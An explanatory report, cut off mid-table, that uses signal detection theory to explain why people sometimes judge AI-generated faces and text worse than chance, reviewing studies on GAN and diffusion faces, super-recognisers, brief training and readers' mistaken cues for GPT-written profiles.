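# Why human judges sometimes detect AI-generated content worse than chance

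## How detection is measured and what "below chance" means

AI systems can produce portraits of people who do not exist, as well as poems, songs, voices and one side of a conversation. Researchers test whether people can tell this material from its human counterpart, usually by mixing the two and asking people to judge each piece. Random guessing is right half the time on average, so researchers usually measure how far people's accuracy exceeds 50%, but in some experiments it falls below that level.

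Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, showed 110 people a mix of real portrait photographs and fictional faces from ChatGPT. The participants judged only about 20% of the AI faces to be computer-generated, compared with about 38% of the real photographs.

If participants had seen no difference between the two kinds of face, they should have suspected both equally often. They suspected the real ones nearly twice as often, so they must have responded to some difference but mistaken which kind of face it indicated. Describing this result properly requires a few tools from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions made on uncertain evidence. The theory emerged in the early 1950s from statistics and psychophysics, the measurement of sensation. In this report, an *AI item* is a face, text, song or voice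 that an AI system made, and a *human item* is one that a person made, or a photograph of a person. The *judge* is the person who has to tell them apart.

### What counts as chance

In a *yes/no task*, the judge sees one item and says whether it is AI or human. Kramer's participants did this for 96 portraits, half of them AI, with no time limit and no feedback. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave US government intelligence analysts the same kind of task in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*. Before any training, the study's reference group correctly classified 78% of the AI images and 67% of the real ones, or 72% overall. This is above chance, and below-chance results are not the norm.

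In a *forced-choice task*, a judge sees an AI item and a human item together and picks which is which. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, gave each participant a short story and two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model. Half the participants had to pick the AI's answer, and the other half had to pick the person's. Judges in this kind of task only compare the two answers, so they don't have to decide how suspicious an answer must be before they call it AI.

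Chance depends on the design of the task. It is 50% in a two-item forced choice, and 50% in a yes/no task if half the items are AI. In another of their experiments, Kramer and colleagues showed participants three photographs of a celebrity and asked which one, if any, was computer-generated. With four possible answers, chance was 25%, so the participants' accuracy of 41% was above chance. In the experiment with fictional faces, an accuracy of 41% (estimated by a statistical model; the raw figure was 43%) was below chance.

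Even the 25% chance level depends on an assumption about how a judge who knows nothing would answer. Half of the three-photograph displays contained no AI image, so a participant who always answered "all real" would have scored 50% without knowing anything. Participants correctly answered "all real" on half of the displays without an AI image. If they had given that answer on half of *all* displays and spread their remaining guesses evenly, they would have found the AI image in about 17% of the displays that had one. They found it in 33%, so they did know something. Raw accuracy combines a judge's ability to detect AI images with any tendency to favor certain answers.

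The names of the two tasks also cause confusion. Georgeson warns in *Sensitivity and Bias*, a set of course notes on signal detection, that researchers often mistake a one-item task for a forced choice because the judge must choose between two answers. The number of items on the screen determines which task it is. Some papers in the face literature use the label "two-alternative forced choice" for experiments that showed one face at a time, even though the two designs require different formulas.

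### Sensitivity and criterion

In signal detection theory, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) describe it in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, every item gives the judge an impression of some strength. Here the impression is how AI-like the item seems. These impressions vary among both AI items and human items, so they form two overlapping bell curves along a single axis. The judge sets a threshold on that axis and answers "AI" whenever an impression exceeds it.

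Two rates fully describe a judge's performance in a yes/no task. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of AI items that the judge calls AI, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of human items that the judge calls AI. A lower threshold raises both rates, so a suspicious judge has a higher H and a higher F than a trusting one. With a fixed threshold, H can rise while F falls only if the two curves move further apart.

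To separate the threshold from the distance, the theory converts each rate into a z-score. The function z takes a percentage and returns the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(30%) is −0.52. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so an increase from 89% to 99% covers more than one standard deviation, while an increase from 50% to 60% covers only a quarter of one.

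Two measures follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

*Sensitivity*, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the judge cannot tell AI items from human ones. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the judge leans towards answering "human". In Stanislaw and Todorov's textbook example, a judge with H = 93.3% and F = 30.9% has z-scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which give a d′ of 2.0 and a c of −0.5. This judge separates the two kinds of item well but leans slightly towards answering "yes".

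Percent correct can't replace d′ because it also depends on the judge's threshold. Georgeson imagines doctors who catch 80% of tumours with 20% false alarms, and a machine that catches 98% with 38% false alarms. Both are right 80% of the time when half the plates show tumours, but the doctors' d′ is 1.68 and the machine's is 2.36. The machine separates the plates better, but its low threshold for reporting a tumour reduces its percent correct.

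Scoring conventions differ between studies, which matters when comparing them. Some experimenters treat the human items as the signal, which leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c relative to the scoring used here. Some also omit the minus sign from the formula for c, as does the entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, so that a positive c means a lean towards "yes". A judge who never or always answers "AI" has rates of exactly 0% or 100%, which have infinite z-scores. The most common remedy is to adjust only the extreme rate, by half a response. With 50 AI items, a hit rate of 0% becomes 0.5/50, or 1%, and 100% becomes 99%.

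Experimenters must also decide how to count "not sure" answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people judged whether their teammates were AI or human, excludes these answers from both H and F. Counting them as failures to spot the AI would give a lower hit rate from the same data.

In a forced-choice task the judge compares two impressions. The difference between them is noisier than either one alone, by a factor of √2, and this is where the conversion comes from:

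d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

A judge with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward either answer is right 69% of the time in a yes/no task and 76% of the time in a two-item forced choice, because comparing items side by side is easier. Applying the yes/no formula to forced choices therefore inflates d′ by a factor of √2, which explains some apparent disagreements in the literature. Zhao and colleagues report a d′ of 1.36 for people picking out GPT-4's answers, but they apply the yes/no formula to the order of the two answers and do not divide by √2. On the yes/no scale, the figure is roughly 0.96.

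### Judging the ordering instead of the answers

Each pair of H and F describes a judge's performance at one threshold. A judge who gives graded answers, such as confidence ratings from "surely human" to "surely AI", provides many thresholds, because an analyst can draw the line between "AI" and "human" at any point on the scale. Plotting H against F for every possible line gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is 1 when the judge rates every AI item as more AI-like than every human item, 0.5 when the ordering is random, and below 0.5 when the judge tends to rate human items as more AI-like. AUC also equals the proportion correct that the same judge should reach in a two-item forced choice.

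*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows what a hit rate alone can miss, though its judges are language models, not people. Four commercial models judged short German chat messages, some written by students and some by AI. None identified more than 16% of the AI messages, however the question was worded. By hit rate alone, all four look equally poor at detection, but their confidence ratings differed widely. GPT-5.4-mini's AUC was between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the wording, which means it tended to rate the students' messages as more likely to be AI than the AI messages. Claude Opus 4.6's AUC was between 0.69 and 0.90, so it separated the messages well, but its threshold for answering "AI" was so high that it almost never did.

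### When accuracy can fall below one half

The share correct on AI items is H. The share correct on human items is 1 − F, since every human item that the judge does not call AI is a correct answer. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = ½[H + (1 − F)] = ½ + (H − F)/2

Balanced accuracy falls below 50% if and only if F is larger than H, meaning that judges call human items AI more often than they call AI items AI. A bias toward one answer is not enough to cause this. A judge who ignores the items and answers "human" 99 times in 100 has an H of 1%, an F of 1%, and a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%. A judge who ignores the items and answers "AI" to nearly everything also scores 50%.

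Because z rises steadily with the percentage, d′ is negative exactly when F exceeds H. For any one judge, then, a negative d′ is equivalent to a balanced accuracy below 50%. Laubrock concludes that a bias towards "human" only shifts the criterion for all items alike, whereas sensitivity below chance means that the evidence itself is reversed, so AI items tend to seem more human than human items do. (Inferring this from a negative d′ assumes that the impressions from AI and human items have the same spread, which cannot be checked with a plain yes/no task.) Researchers who study faces usually call this pattern *hyperrealism*, meaning that people judge AI items human more often than they judge human items human. This is equivalent to F exceeding H, because F and H are the rates of the opposite answer, "AI".

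Overall accuracy, the plain share of correct answers, equals balanced accuracy only when the two kinds of item are equally numerous. If a fraction p of the items are AI, then

overall accuracy = p · H + (1 − p)(1 − F)

and the mixture starts to matter a great deal. H, F, d′ and AUC do not depend on it, as long as the judge keeps the same threshold.

### Two judges who miss seven AI items in ten

A judge who cannot tell AI from human items might answer "AI" 30% of the time for both, so H and F are both 30%. The two z-scores are then equal and d′ is 0. The criterion is 0.52, a marked lean towards "human". That lean alone produces the judge's 30% accuracy on AI items, which looks poor, and 70% accuracy on human items, which looks respectable.

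Suppose a judge can't tell AI content from human content and labels 30% of items as AI regardless of their source. If half the items are AI, the judge is right 50% of the time. If 80% are AI, the figure is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. If 20% are AI, it is 62%. The same judge can therefore score below, at or above chance depending on the proportion of AI items in the test.

*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reports average rates of H = 30.5% and F = 47.8%, calculated from an earlier experiment with White faces. A judge with these rates has a balanced accuracy of ½ + (30.5% − 47.8%)/2, or about 41%. The z-scores are −0.51 and −0.06, so d′ is about −0.45 and c is 0.28. This judge has almost the same hit rate as the leaning judge and leans less towards "human", but does worse.

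A forced-choice test would distinguish the leaning judge from the reversed judge because its scores don't depend on a threshold. The leaning judge should score 50%, and the reversed judge about 37% by the √2 formula. Reversed judges should score lower in a forced choice than in a yes/no task for the same reason that skilled judges score higher.

The experiments of Kramer and colleagues come close to providing a real example of each case. With fictional faces, H was about 20% and F about 38%. With celebrity faces, which ChatGPT generated from real photographs of the same people, H was 32% and F was 30%. Participants missed more than two thirds of the AI faces both times, but they performed below chance only with the fictional faces.

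| | H | F | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case: pure lean | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0 | 0.52 |
| Worked case: reversed | 30.5% | 47.8% | 41% | −0.45 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT faces, fictional people | 20% | 38% | 41% | −0.50 | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT faces, celebrities | 32% | 30% | 51% | 0.10 | 0.49 |

The lean towards "real photo" was almost the same for the fictional faces and the celebrities, with a c of about 0.5 for both, but d′ differed. Both measures changed in a further experiment with the celebrities, in which the researchers put two photographs labelled as real on either side of the face in question. H rose from 32% to 56% and F from 30% to 38%. Part of this rise came from greater suspicion, as the fall in c from 0.49 to 0.10 shows. But if suspicion alone had raised H to 56%, F would have risen to more than 50%. The participants had also become better at telling the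 images apart, and d′ rose to 0.46.

"People spotted only 30% of the fakes" and "people were 41% accurate overall" are different findings, because the first gives only H. If the same people also called 5% of the human items AI, they are cautious about calling items AI but fairly good at telling the two kinds apart, with a d′ of about 1.1. If they called 30% of the human items AI, they cannot distinguish the two. If they called 48% of the human items AI, they are applying that label to human items more often than to AI items. An experimenter who tests only AI items cannot tell which of these cases is true. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts testing a single class of items among the surprisingly common mistakes in the literature on memory, where the same arithmetic applies.

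The overall figure of 41% is far more informative if the test had equal numbers of AI and human items, because H minus F must then be minus 18 percentage points, whatever the lean. It shows much less if the numbers were unequal. The judge with the pure lean, for example, would also score 41% if about 72% of the items were AI.

### What a judge with negative d′ knows

Textbooks have traditionally treated a negative d′ as an accident. Stanislaw and Todorov mention two sources, sampling error and response confusion, where a judge presses "yes" when meaning "no". Sampling error could plausibly explain a single judge's negative score. Someone with no sensitivity who sees 48 AI faces and 48 human ones will get a d′ more than about 0.26 away from zero one time in three. Sampling error is not a plausible explanation for the average of a whole experiment. The mean d′ of −0.50 for ChatGPT's fictional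 faces is more than five standard errors below zero.

Response confusion does not explain the below-chance results either. Kramer and colleagues mixed four obviously distorted computer images into the series and excluded anyone who misjudged even one. A participant who had swapped the buttons throughout would have failed that check.

The remaining possibility is that the judges perceive a real difference but attach the labels the wrong way round. Reversing every answer of a judge at −0.45 gives a hit rate of 69.5% and a false-alarm rate of 52.2%, for a balanced accuracy of 59%. Reversing the answers of a judge at zero doesn't help, because H and F remain equal. Someone who knew about the reversal could therefore beat chance by choosing the opposite of each answer the judge at −0.45 gave. The judge cannot do this unaided, because none of these experiments gave feedback, and nothing else in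 the task shows whether a confident answer is right.

Zhao and colleagues found the cause of one such reversal, again with a language model as judge. They asked GPT-4 to pick the human's answer from each pair, and it picked the AI's answer so often that its d′ was −1.11 on their scale. Length was the most informative feature in the material, and GPT-4's own answers were longer than people's, but as a judge it treated length as a sign of a human writer.

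Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent and predicted by object recognition ability*, reports something similar in people, in a conference abstract on two studies with 68 and 101 participants. Most observers were quite sensitive to the difference between ChatGPT's faces and webcam photographs, as measured by the absolute value of d′. But whether they correctly identified which faces were artificial depended on their general ability to recognise objects.

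If observers differ in this way, averages can mislead. When half the judges have a d′ of +1 and half a d′ of −1, the group's mean is zero, just as it would be if nobody could detect any difference. Kramer and colleagues' data on ChatGPT's faces show signs of such a mixture. Their test statistics imply that the standard deviation of d′ between participants was about 1 for the fictional faces and 0.6 for the celebrities, where luck alone would produce less than 0.3. So even the celebrity experiment, whose average is close to a pure lean, probably included some people who could tell the images apart and some who had them reversed. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* computes d′ for each participant as well as for the pooled sample, to check whether a near-chance total conceals individuals who do better.

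The size of d′ also depends on the order of averaging. Miller and colleagues computed d′ for each person and then took the mean, which gave −0.59 for the experiment behind the reversed case above. Computing d′ from the average rates gives −0.45. For example, one judge might have an H of 50% and an F of 84%, and another an H of 16% and an F of 50%. Each has a d′ of −0.99, but their average rates, 33% and 67%, give only −0.88. Pooling judges with different thresholds moves d′ towards zero, so pooled figures tend to understate a reversal. This probably explains most of the gap between −0.45 and −0.59.

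Below-chance results have several possible explanations, and more than one can apply at once. Judges may rely on *reversed cues*, features that do distinguish AI from human content but that judges associate with the wrong source, as GPT-4 did with length. Judges may also lean towards answering "human". This lean alone leaves balanced accuracy at 50%, but it can produce very low scores on AI items, and low overall scores when most items are AI-generated. The reversal may also result from how items were selected rather than from the judges, if experimenters choose the most convincing AI items and compare them with whatever human items are available. For example, a group of 110 people judging ChatGPT's fictional faces showed both a strong lean towards "human" and a negative d′, so two of these explanations may overlap.

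## Faces: the case that judges see the difference but reverse the labels

The idea that people notice real differences but reverse the labels rests mainly on experiments with portraits. For *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) assembled 400 photographs of real people and 400 faces made by Nvidia's image generator StyleGAN2. Each set had equal numbers of Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces. In the first experiment, 315 people each judged whether 128 faces were real or synthetic. They were right 48.2% of the time, according to *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026). That looks like guessing, and the word "indistinguishable" in the 2022 title reflects this reading.

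### A reversal in White faces only

Miller and colleagues split the same data by race. Participants judged White AI faces to be human 69.5% of the time and real White faces to be human only 52.2% of the time, for a mean d′ of −0.59. For all other faces, the figures were nearly equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%. White faces made up a quarter of the collection. Averaging 41% accuracy on that quarter with 50% on the rest gives 48%, so the large reversal for White faces is barely visible in the overall figure.

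Participants called real White faces human about as often as other real faces (52.2% against 51.3%), so the racial difference appeared only in the AI faces. A general tendency to see White people as more human cannot explain this, because it would have made participants call real White faces human more often too.

Miller and colleagues trace it to the generator's training data, which contained far more White faces than faces of any other group. They classified 1,046 randomly chosen photographs from the Flickr collection used to train StyleGAN2, and 69% showed White people. The race of the judges seems to matter less. About 73% of the participants were White, and they did not differ significantly from the others in how they judged White faces.

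Miller and colleagues also found the effect in a new experiment, in which 124 White American adults each judged 50 AI and 50 human faces from the White set with no time limit. They called 65.9% of the AI faces human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones, and their mean d′ was −0.49. The reversal was stronger for male faces (−0.65) than for female faces (−0.33). Again, the rate for real faces hardly varied, at about 51% for both sexes, while the rate for AI faces was 71% for male faces and 61% for female ones.

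Participants also agreed with one another about individual faces. They judged one AI-generated woman to be human 93% of the time, and one real man to be AI-generated 90% of the time. Four of the five faces they most often called human came from StyleGAN2, and four of the five they most often called AI were photographs. About 62 people judged each face, so if they had been guessing, the share who called it human would have fallen between 30% and 70% for nearly every face. Because they agreed more closely than that, they must have been responding to something in the images.

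Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022), in *On the realness of people who do not exist*, had already reported that people judge GAN faces real more often than real faces, though with AI faces preselected for realism. (A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is the type of system to which StyleGAN2 belongs.)

### Confidence that runs the wrong way

After each face, Miller's participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Those who made more errors on AI faces were more confident (r = 0.39), whereas those who made more errors on human faces were less confident (r = −0.24). Miller and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who perform badly overestimate their competence. But both correlations could arise simply because confident people answer "human" more often, since that answer is wrong for AI faces and right for human faces.

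A more informative measure, *meta-d′*, describes how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their incorrect ones, in the same units as d′. A person tends to be more confident when right if their meta-d′ is positive, and more confident when wrong if it is negative. At zero, confidence carries no information about accuracy. In Miller's experiment, 59% of participants had a negative meta-d′, and 51% had negative values for both meta-d′ and d′. About 18% had positive values for both. The correlation between the two measures was 0.48.

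Reversed cues would produce this pattern without a separate failure of self-knowledge. In signal detection theory, confidence depends on how far an impression lies from the judge's threshold. If AI faces tend to seem more human than real ones, the faces that seem most human will usually be AI, so the judge's most confident answers will be wrong most often. A judge who sees no difference and leans towards answering "human" should have a meta-d′ near zero, because confident and unconfident answers would be wrong equally often.

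### Why AI faces might look too typical

To explain the reversal, Miller and colleagues turned to *face-space theory*, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. The theory represents each face as a point in a space with many dimensions. It does not specify the dimensions, but they could include the distance between the eyes or the length of the nose. The average face is at the centre, and distinctive faces are further out. Most people are close to average on most dimensions, so faces cluster near the centre. People easily confuse these faces with one another, which makes them harder to remember but also makes them look familiar. Average faces also tend to be attractive.

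*Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) describes why a GAN tends to produce faces from this crowded region. A generator network turns a list of random numbers into an image. A discriminator network is trained to tell these images from real photographs, and training penalises the generator whenever the discriminator succeeds. Common kinds of face appear often in the training photographs, so the generator learns to make them well. Unusual faces are rarer, and the generated ones are more likely to contain visible errors. Users can also restrict the random numbers to the middle of their range, which gives cleaner images but less variety.

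The theory therefore predicts that AI faces look more average, familiar and attractive than real ones, and less memorable. All four predictions held for the StyleGAN2 faces. On scales from 0 to 100, people rated AI faces as less distinctive than real ones (a mean of 40 compared with 53) and more familiar (31 compared with 22). These differences would fool judges if they expect real people to look familiar and unremarkable.

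### Which features misled the judges

To test this, Miller and colleagues used the *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge things they cannot observe directly. Here, judges infer a face's origin from its visible features, or cues. The model has two measures for each cue. *Cue validity* is how strongly the feature is associated with AI or human origin, and *cue use* is how strongly, and in which direction, it affects the judge's answer. Multiplying them gives the cue's contribution to the judgment. If AI faces are more symmetrical and judges take symmetry as a sign of AI, the product is positive and the cue helps. If they take it as a sign of a human, the product is negative and symmetry is a *reversed cue*.

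To get ratings from people who were not trying to detect AI, Miller and colleagues recruited 610 new participants, did not mention AI, and excluded anyone who guessed that some faces were artificial. Each participant rated faces on one of 14 attributes, and at least 20 people rated each face on each attribute. Four attributes came from face-space theory, nine came from the reasons participants in the earlier experiment gave for their answers, and the last was age, included as a control. The researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 200 faces and compared them with the share of earlier participants who had called that face human. Together, the 14 attributes explained 62% of the variation in that share.

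The table gives the standardised coefficients for ten of the attributes. A positive validity means that AI faces have more of the attribute, and a positive use means that the attribute moves judges towards answering "AI". (Miller and colleagues treat human faces as the signal, so the table flips both signs, which leaves the products unchanged.)

| Attribute | Cue validity | Cue use | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
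| Well proportioned | 0.81 | −0.58 | −0.47 |
| Familiar | 0.52 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Memorable | −0.64 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Attractive | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Symmetrical | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Consistent lighting | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Image quality | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Expressive | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.06 |
| Smooth skin | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Distinctive | −0.68 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

AI faces were better proportioned, more familiar-looking and less memorable than real faces, and judges took each of these as a sign of a real person. They used attractiveness, symmetry and lighting correctly. The misleading cues had a combined effect of −0.67, compared with 0.37 for the helpful ones, so on balance the cues misled judges.

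Proportion accounted for most of the reversal. Raters gave AI faces an average of 71 out of 100 for proportion and real faces 50, the largest gap for any attribute. Yet few of the earlier participants had mentioned it when explaining their answers. Of the 546 points that the researchers coded from those explanations, only 31 concerned proportions or whether the features fitted together, compared with 55 about skin and wrinkles. Judges relied heavily on smooth skin, but it was almost equally common in AI and real faces, so it added noise to their answers without reversing them.

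Miller and colleagues list distinctiveness, image quality and expressiveness as helpful cues that judges failed to use. The distinctiveness result fits poorly with the face-space explanation, which centers on averageness. AI faces were clearly more average than human faces, but averageness had almost no influence on judges' answers once the other attributes were taken into account. If the theory is right, it must work through features that accompany averageness, such as good proportions and a familiar look.

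Miller and colleagues write that their attributes explain most of the hyperrealism effect, but their coefficients suggest slightly less than half. The total effect is −0.41, and −0.22 remains after accounting for all 14 attributes. The attributes also overlap, so the coefficient for symmetry only compares faces that differ in symmetry but match in proportion and every other attribute. The evidence is also correlational, because the researchers did not alter a face's proportions to see whether people's answers changed.

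Even so, ordinary people's impressions of the images the judges saw contained enough information to tell the AI faces from the human ones. Miller and colleagues trained a *random forest*, a standard machine-learning classifier, to predict the origin of a face from the same 14 average ratings. Tested on faces held back from training, it correctly identified 93 of the 100 AI faces and 95 of the 100 human ones, a d′ of about 3.1. The best human judge reached 80% accuracy. The classifier had two large advantages, since it learned from correctly labelled examples and each rating combined the impressions of at least 20 people.

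### Forced choices and super-recognisers

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested the reversal with StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. They used 80 AI faces and 80 photographs, three quarters of them White. They also compared two control groups of ordinary people with *super-recognisers*, who have an exceptional ability to recognise faces and had scored far above average on at least three standard tests. One control group came from the recruitment site Prolific and the other from a database of volunteers with typical scores on the same tests.

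In the yes/no task, both control groups performed well below chance, with mean sensitivity (d′) of −0.49 and −0.47. Super-recognisers scored 0.02, which is about chance. All three groups leaned towards answering "real" by about the same amount, so the super-recognisers' advantage came from higher sensitivity rather than a greater readiness to call faces fake.

A forced-choice task tests more directly whether a bias towards answering "real" explains the negative scores. Gray and colleagues showed new participants an AI face and a real face side by side, matched for apparent gender and ethnicity, and asked which one was not real. Participants had to choose one face in every pair, so reluctance to call a face AI could not affect their scores. A preference for the left or right side of the screen would only have pulled their accuracy towards 50%, because the AI face appeared on a random side.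 Both control groups chose correctly 42% of the time, significantly below chance, so they must have found the AI face more convincing in most pairs.

The reversal was somewhat smaller than in the yes/no task, with a d′ of about −0.3 in both control groups. Seeing a real face for comparison may have helped a little, and a preference for one side would also shrink the effect. But different people took the two tests, and the difference between the tests in either control group could be due to chance.

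Super-recognisers were right 54% of the time in the forced choice, which is not significantly different from guessing. But their scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and guessing on 80 pairs would produce only about 6. The group must have included people who usually picked the right face and others who usually picked the wrong one, so exceptional face recognition evidently does not keep everyone from reversing the labels.

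Super-recognisers do seem to do better on average. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues (2026) found that 36 super-recognisers outperformed a typical sample by 15% and a group of motivated controls by 7%. According to Gray and colleagues, the super-recognisers in that study also relied less than controls on familiarity and memorability, two of the three cues that misled Miller's participants. This is what one would expect if reversed cues cause the errors. Gray and colleagues also considered whether super-recognisers took more care. The super-recognisers did take longer than the Prolific group in the yes/no task, at 2.2 seconds per face compared with 1.6, but the database controls took 2.3 seconds and did no better than the Prolific group.

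### What five minutes of training changed

Gray and colleagues then repeated both tasks with new participants who had received about five minutes of training. The training pointed out errors in six AI faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. Participants then judged ten faces with feedback after each answer and saw the six examples again. None of these images appeared in the test.

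| Group | Yes/no: H | Yes/no: d′ | Yes/no: c | Forced choice: correct | Forced choice: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.18 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 | 64% | 0.58 |
| Prolific controls, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 | 42% | −0.32 |
| Prolific controls, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% | −0.09 |
| Database controls, untrained | 30% | −0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | −0.31 |

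Training removed the bias towards answering "real" (c fell to about zero) and improved sensitivity. The Prolific controls' hit rate rose from 31% to 51%, and roughly half of that rise came from greater suspicion. If their d′ had stayed at −0.49, a neutral criterion would have raised the hit rate to only about 40%. Forced-choice scores also improved, which greater suspicion cannot explain.

Trained controls no longer performed below chance, but they did not perform above it either. The experiment cannot show whether they stopped relying on the misleading cues or kept relying on them while also spotting enough errors to compensate. Trained super-recognisers performed clearly above chance in both tasks.

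The gain from training did not differ significantly between super-recognisers and controls. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers' advantage does not come from spotting visible errors, since people who already looked for them would have had less to learn. Training improved detection of many AI faces, not just a few obviously flawed ones. In the yes/no task, controls improved by more than 10 percentage points on 47 of the 80 AI faces, and super-recognisers on 55. Gray and colleagues did not test how long the benefit lasts, and they expect such training to become less effective as generators make fewer visible errors.

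### Do newer image generators produce the same reversal?

All the faces discussed so far in this section came from GANs. Many newer generators are *diffusion models*, which create a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) warns that cues from the GAN era may not carry over to them. The lens model gives a reason to expect this, because a new generator can change how valid a cue is while people keep using it as before.

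Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found no reversal when they tested faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. Their 172 participants saw each of 40 faces for 2.75 seconds and classified 65.5% correctly. They called about 57% of the AI faces AI, compared with 26% of the real ones, for a mean d′ of 0.85. They still leaned towards answering "real", with a c of 0.24. Their confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy than that of Miller's participants, since they tended to be surer when they were correct.

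These participants had seen a few labelled examples and completed three practice trials with feedback, which probably helped. But Gray's longer training raised the d′ of ordinary participants by only about 0.4, so this shorter training is unlikely to explain the whole difference between −0.49 and 0.85. The mix of faces may also have contributed, because the set included several ethnic groups and the original reversal occurred only with White faces.

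In a direct comparison, McGuire and colleagues (2026) also found that diffusion faces looked less realistic than faces from the older GANs (*AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*). Their 169 participants were right 58.4% of the time across a mixture of real, GAN and diffusion faces, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*. However, a separate group rated diffusion faces the most trustworthy, at 4.70 on a seven-point scale, followed by GAN faces at 4.36 and real faces at 4.03.

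Smooth skin may explain why people detected Firefly's faces better. Miller's participants treated it as a sign of AI, but it was nearly useless for identifying StyleGAN2 faces. In the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, people who reported relying more on skin smoothness were more accurate. People may have associated smooth skin with AI all along, and the cue may have become useful with Firefly. This evidence is indirect because it depends on participants' accounts of their own strategies.

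Averageness cannot explain the difference between the generators. Ivory and Nightingale located 478 landmarks on each of 1,200 faces and measured how far each face was from the average real face of the same gender and race. GAN and diffusion faces were about equally average, and both were significantly more average than real faces. If averageness were enough to make a face hyperreal, Firefly's diffusion faces should have fooled people too.

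A face's averageness also did not significantly predict how accurately people judged it, in any combination of source, gender and race. GAN faces may still show a small effect, because accuracy fell with averageness in all eight groups, as predicted, by an estimated 1 to 5 percentage points per standard deviation. The measurements covered only the geometry of the face, not its skin or lighting.

Judges do not always reverse the labels for White AI faces either. Sulimani and colleagues took White AI faces from Generated Photos, matched them to studio photographs, and cropped both to grey ovals without hair. Their 54 participants classified about 65% of each kind correctly and did not favour either answer. The result is hard to compare directly with Miller's because participants had already seen each face twice in earlier parts of the experiment, and the cropping removed some cues available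 in other studies.

The reversal has not appeared with diffusion images so far, but the evidence is narrow because the studies by Ivory and colleagues, Ivory and Nightingale, and McGuire and colleagues all used the same collection of Firefly faces. ChatGPT, a newer generator, did produce a reversal. Kramer's participants suspected its fictional faces only about half as often as real photographs.

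## Writing and conversation: the case that readers expect the wrong things of machine text

Miller's participants rarely mentioned facial proportions, although these misled them more than any other feature. Readers of text can usually give a reason for their judgment, such as a slang word, a spelling mistake or a line of verse that makes no sense. Researchers can check these reasons against what machines write.

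Two mechanisms could lead readers to label machine text as human and human text as machine. One is a *false belief* about how machines write. A reader who thinks that chatbots avoid slang will take slang as a sign of a human author, and will be wrong whenever the chatbot uses more of it than people do. The other is *liking*. A reader who assumes that people write better than machines may treat their own enjoyment of a text as evidence of a human author, which misleads them when the machine's texts are more enjoyable. Because liking depends on the reader's reaction as well as the text, two people with identical beliefs about machines could disagree about a poem that only one of them enjoyed.

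### What readers expected of GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) gives the most detailed account of readers' beliefs about AI text, though it used models that are now obsolete. In its six experiments, 4,600 people judged short self-descriptions of the kind found on Airbnb, a dating site and a marketplace for freelancers. The AI versions came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, predecessors of ChatGPT that the researchers had trained further on tens of thousands of real profiles.

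In the three main experiments, readers were right 50% to 52% of the time. Neither a $3 bonus for good performance nor feedback after every answer helped. But readers agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by guessing, which suggests that they shared some habits.

To identify these habits, Jakesch and colleagues asked readers to explain some of their answers and turned the explanations into measurable features. Another 1,300 people marked which profiles seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. The researchers then fitted two statistical models with the same features, one to predict whether readers would suspect a profile of being AI and the other to predict whether it was. Comparing the two is like comparing cue use with cue validity in the lens model. The table shows odds ratios, where a value above 1 means the feature goes with AI and a value below 1 means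 it goes with a human.

| Feature | Readers' suspicion | Actual origin | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 | Helpful |
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 | Helpful |
| Conversational words | 0.95 | 0.90 | Helpful |
| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 | Reversed |
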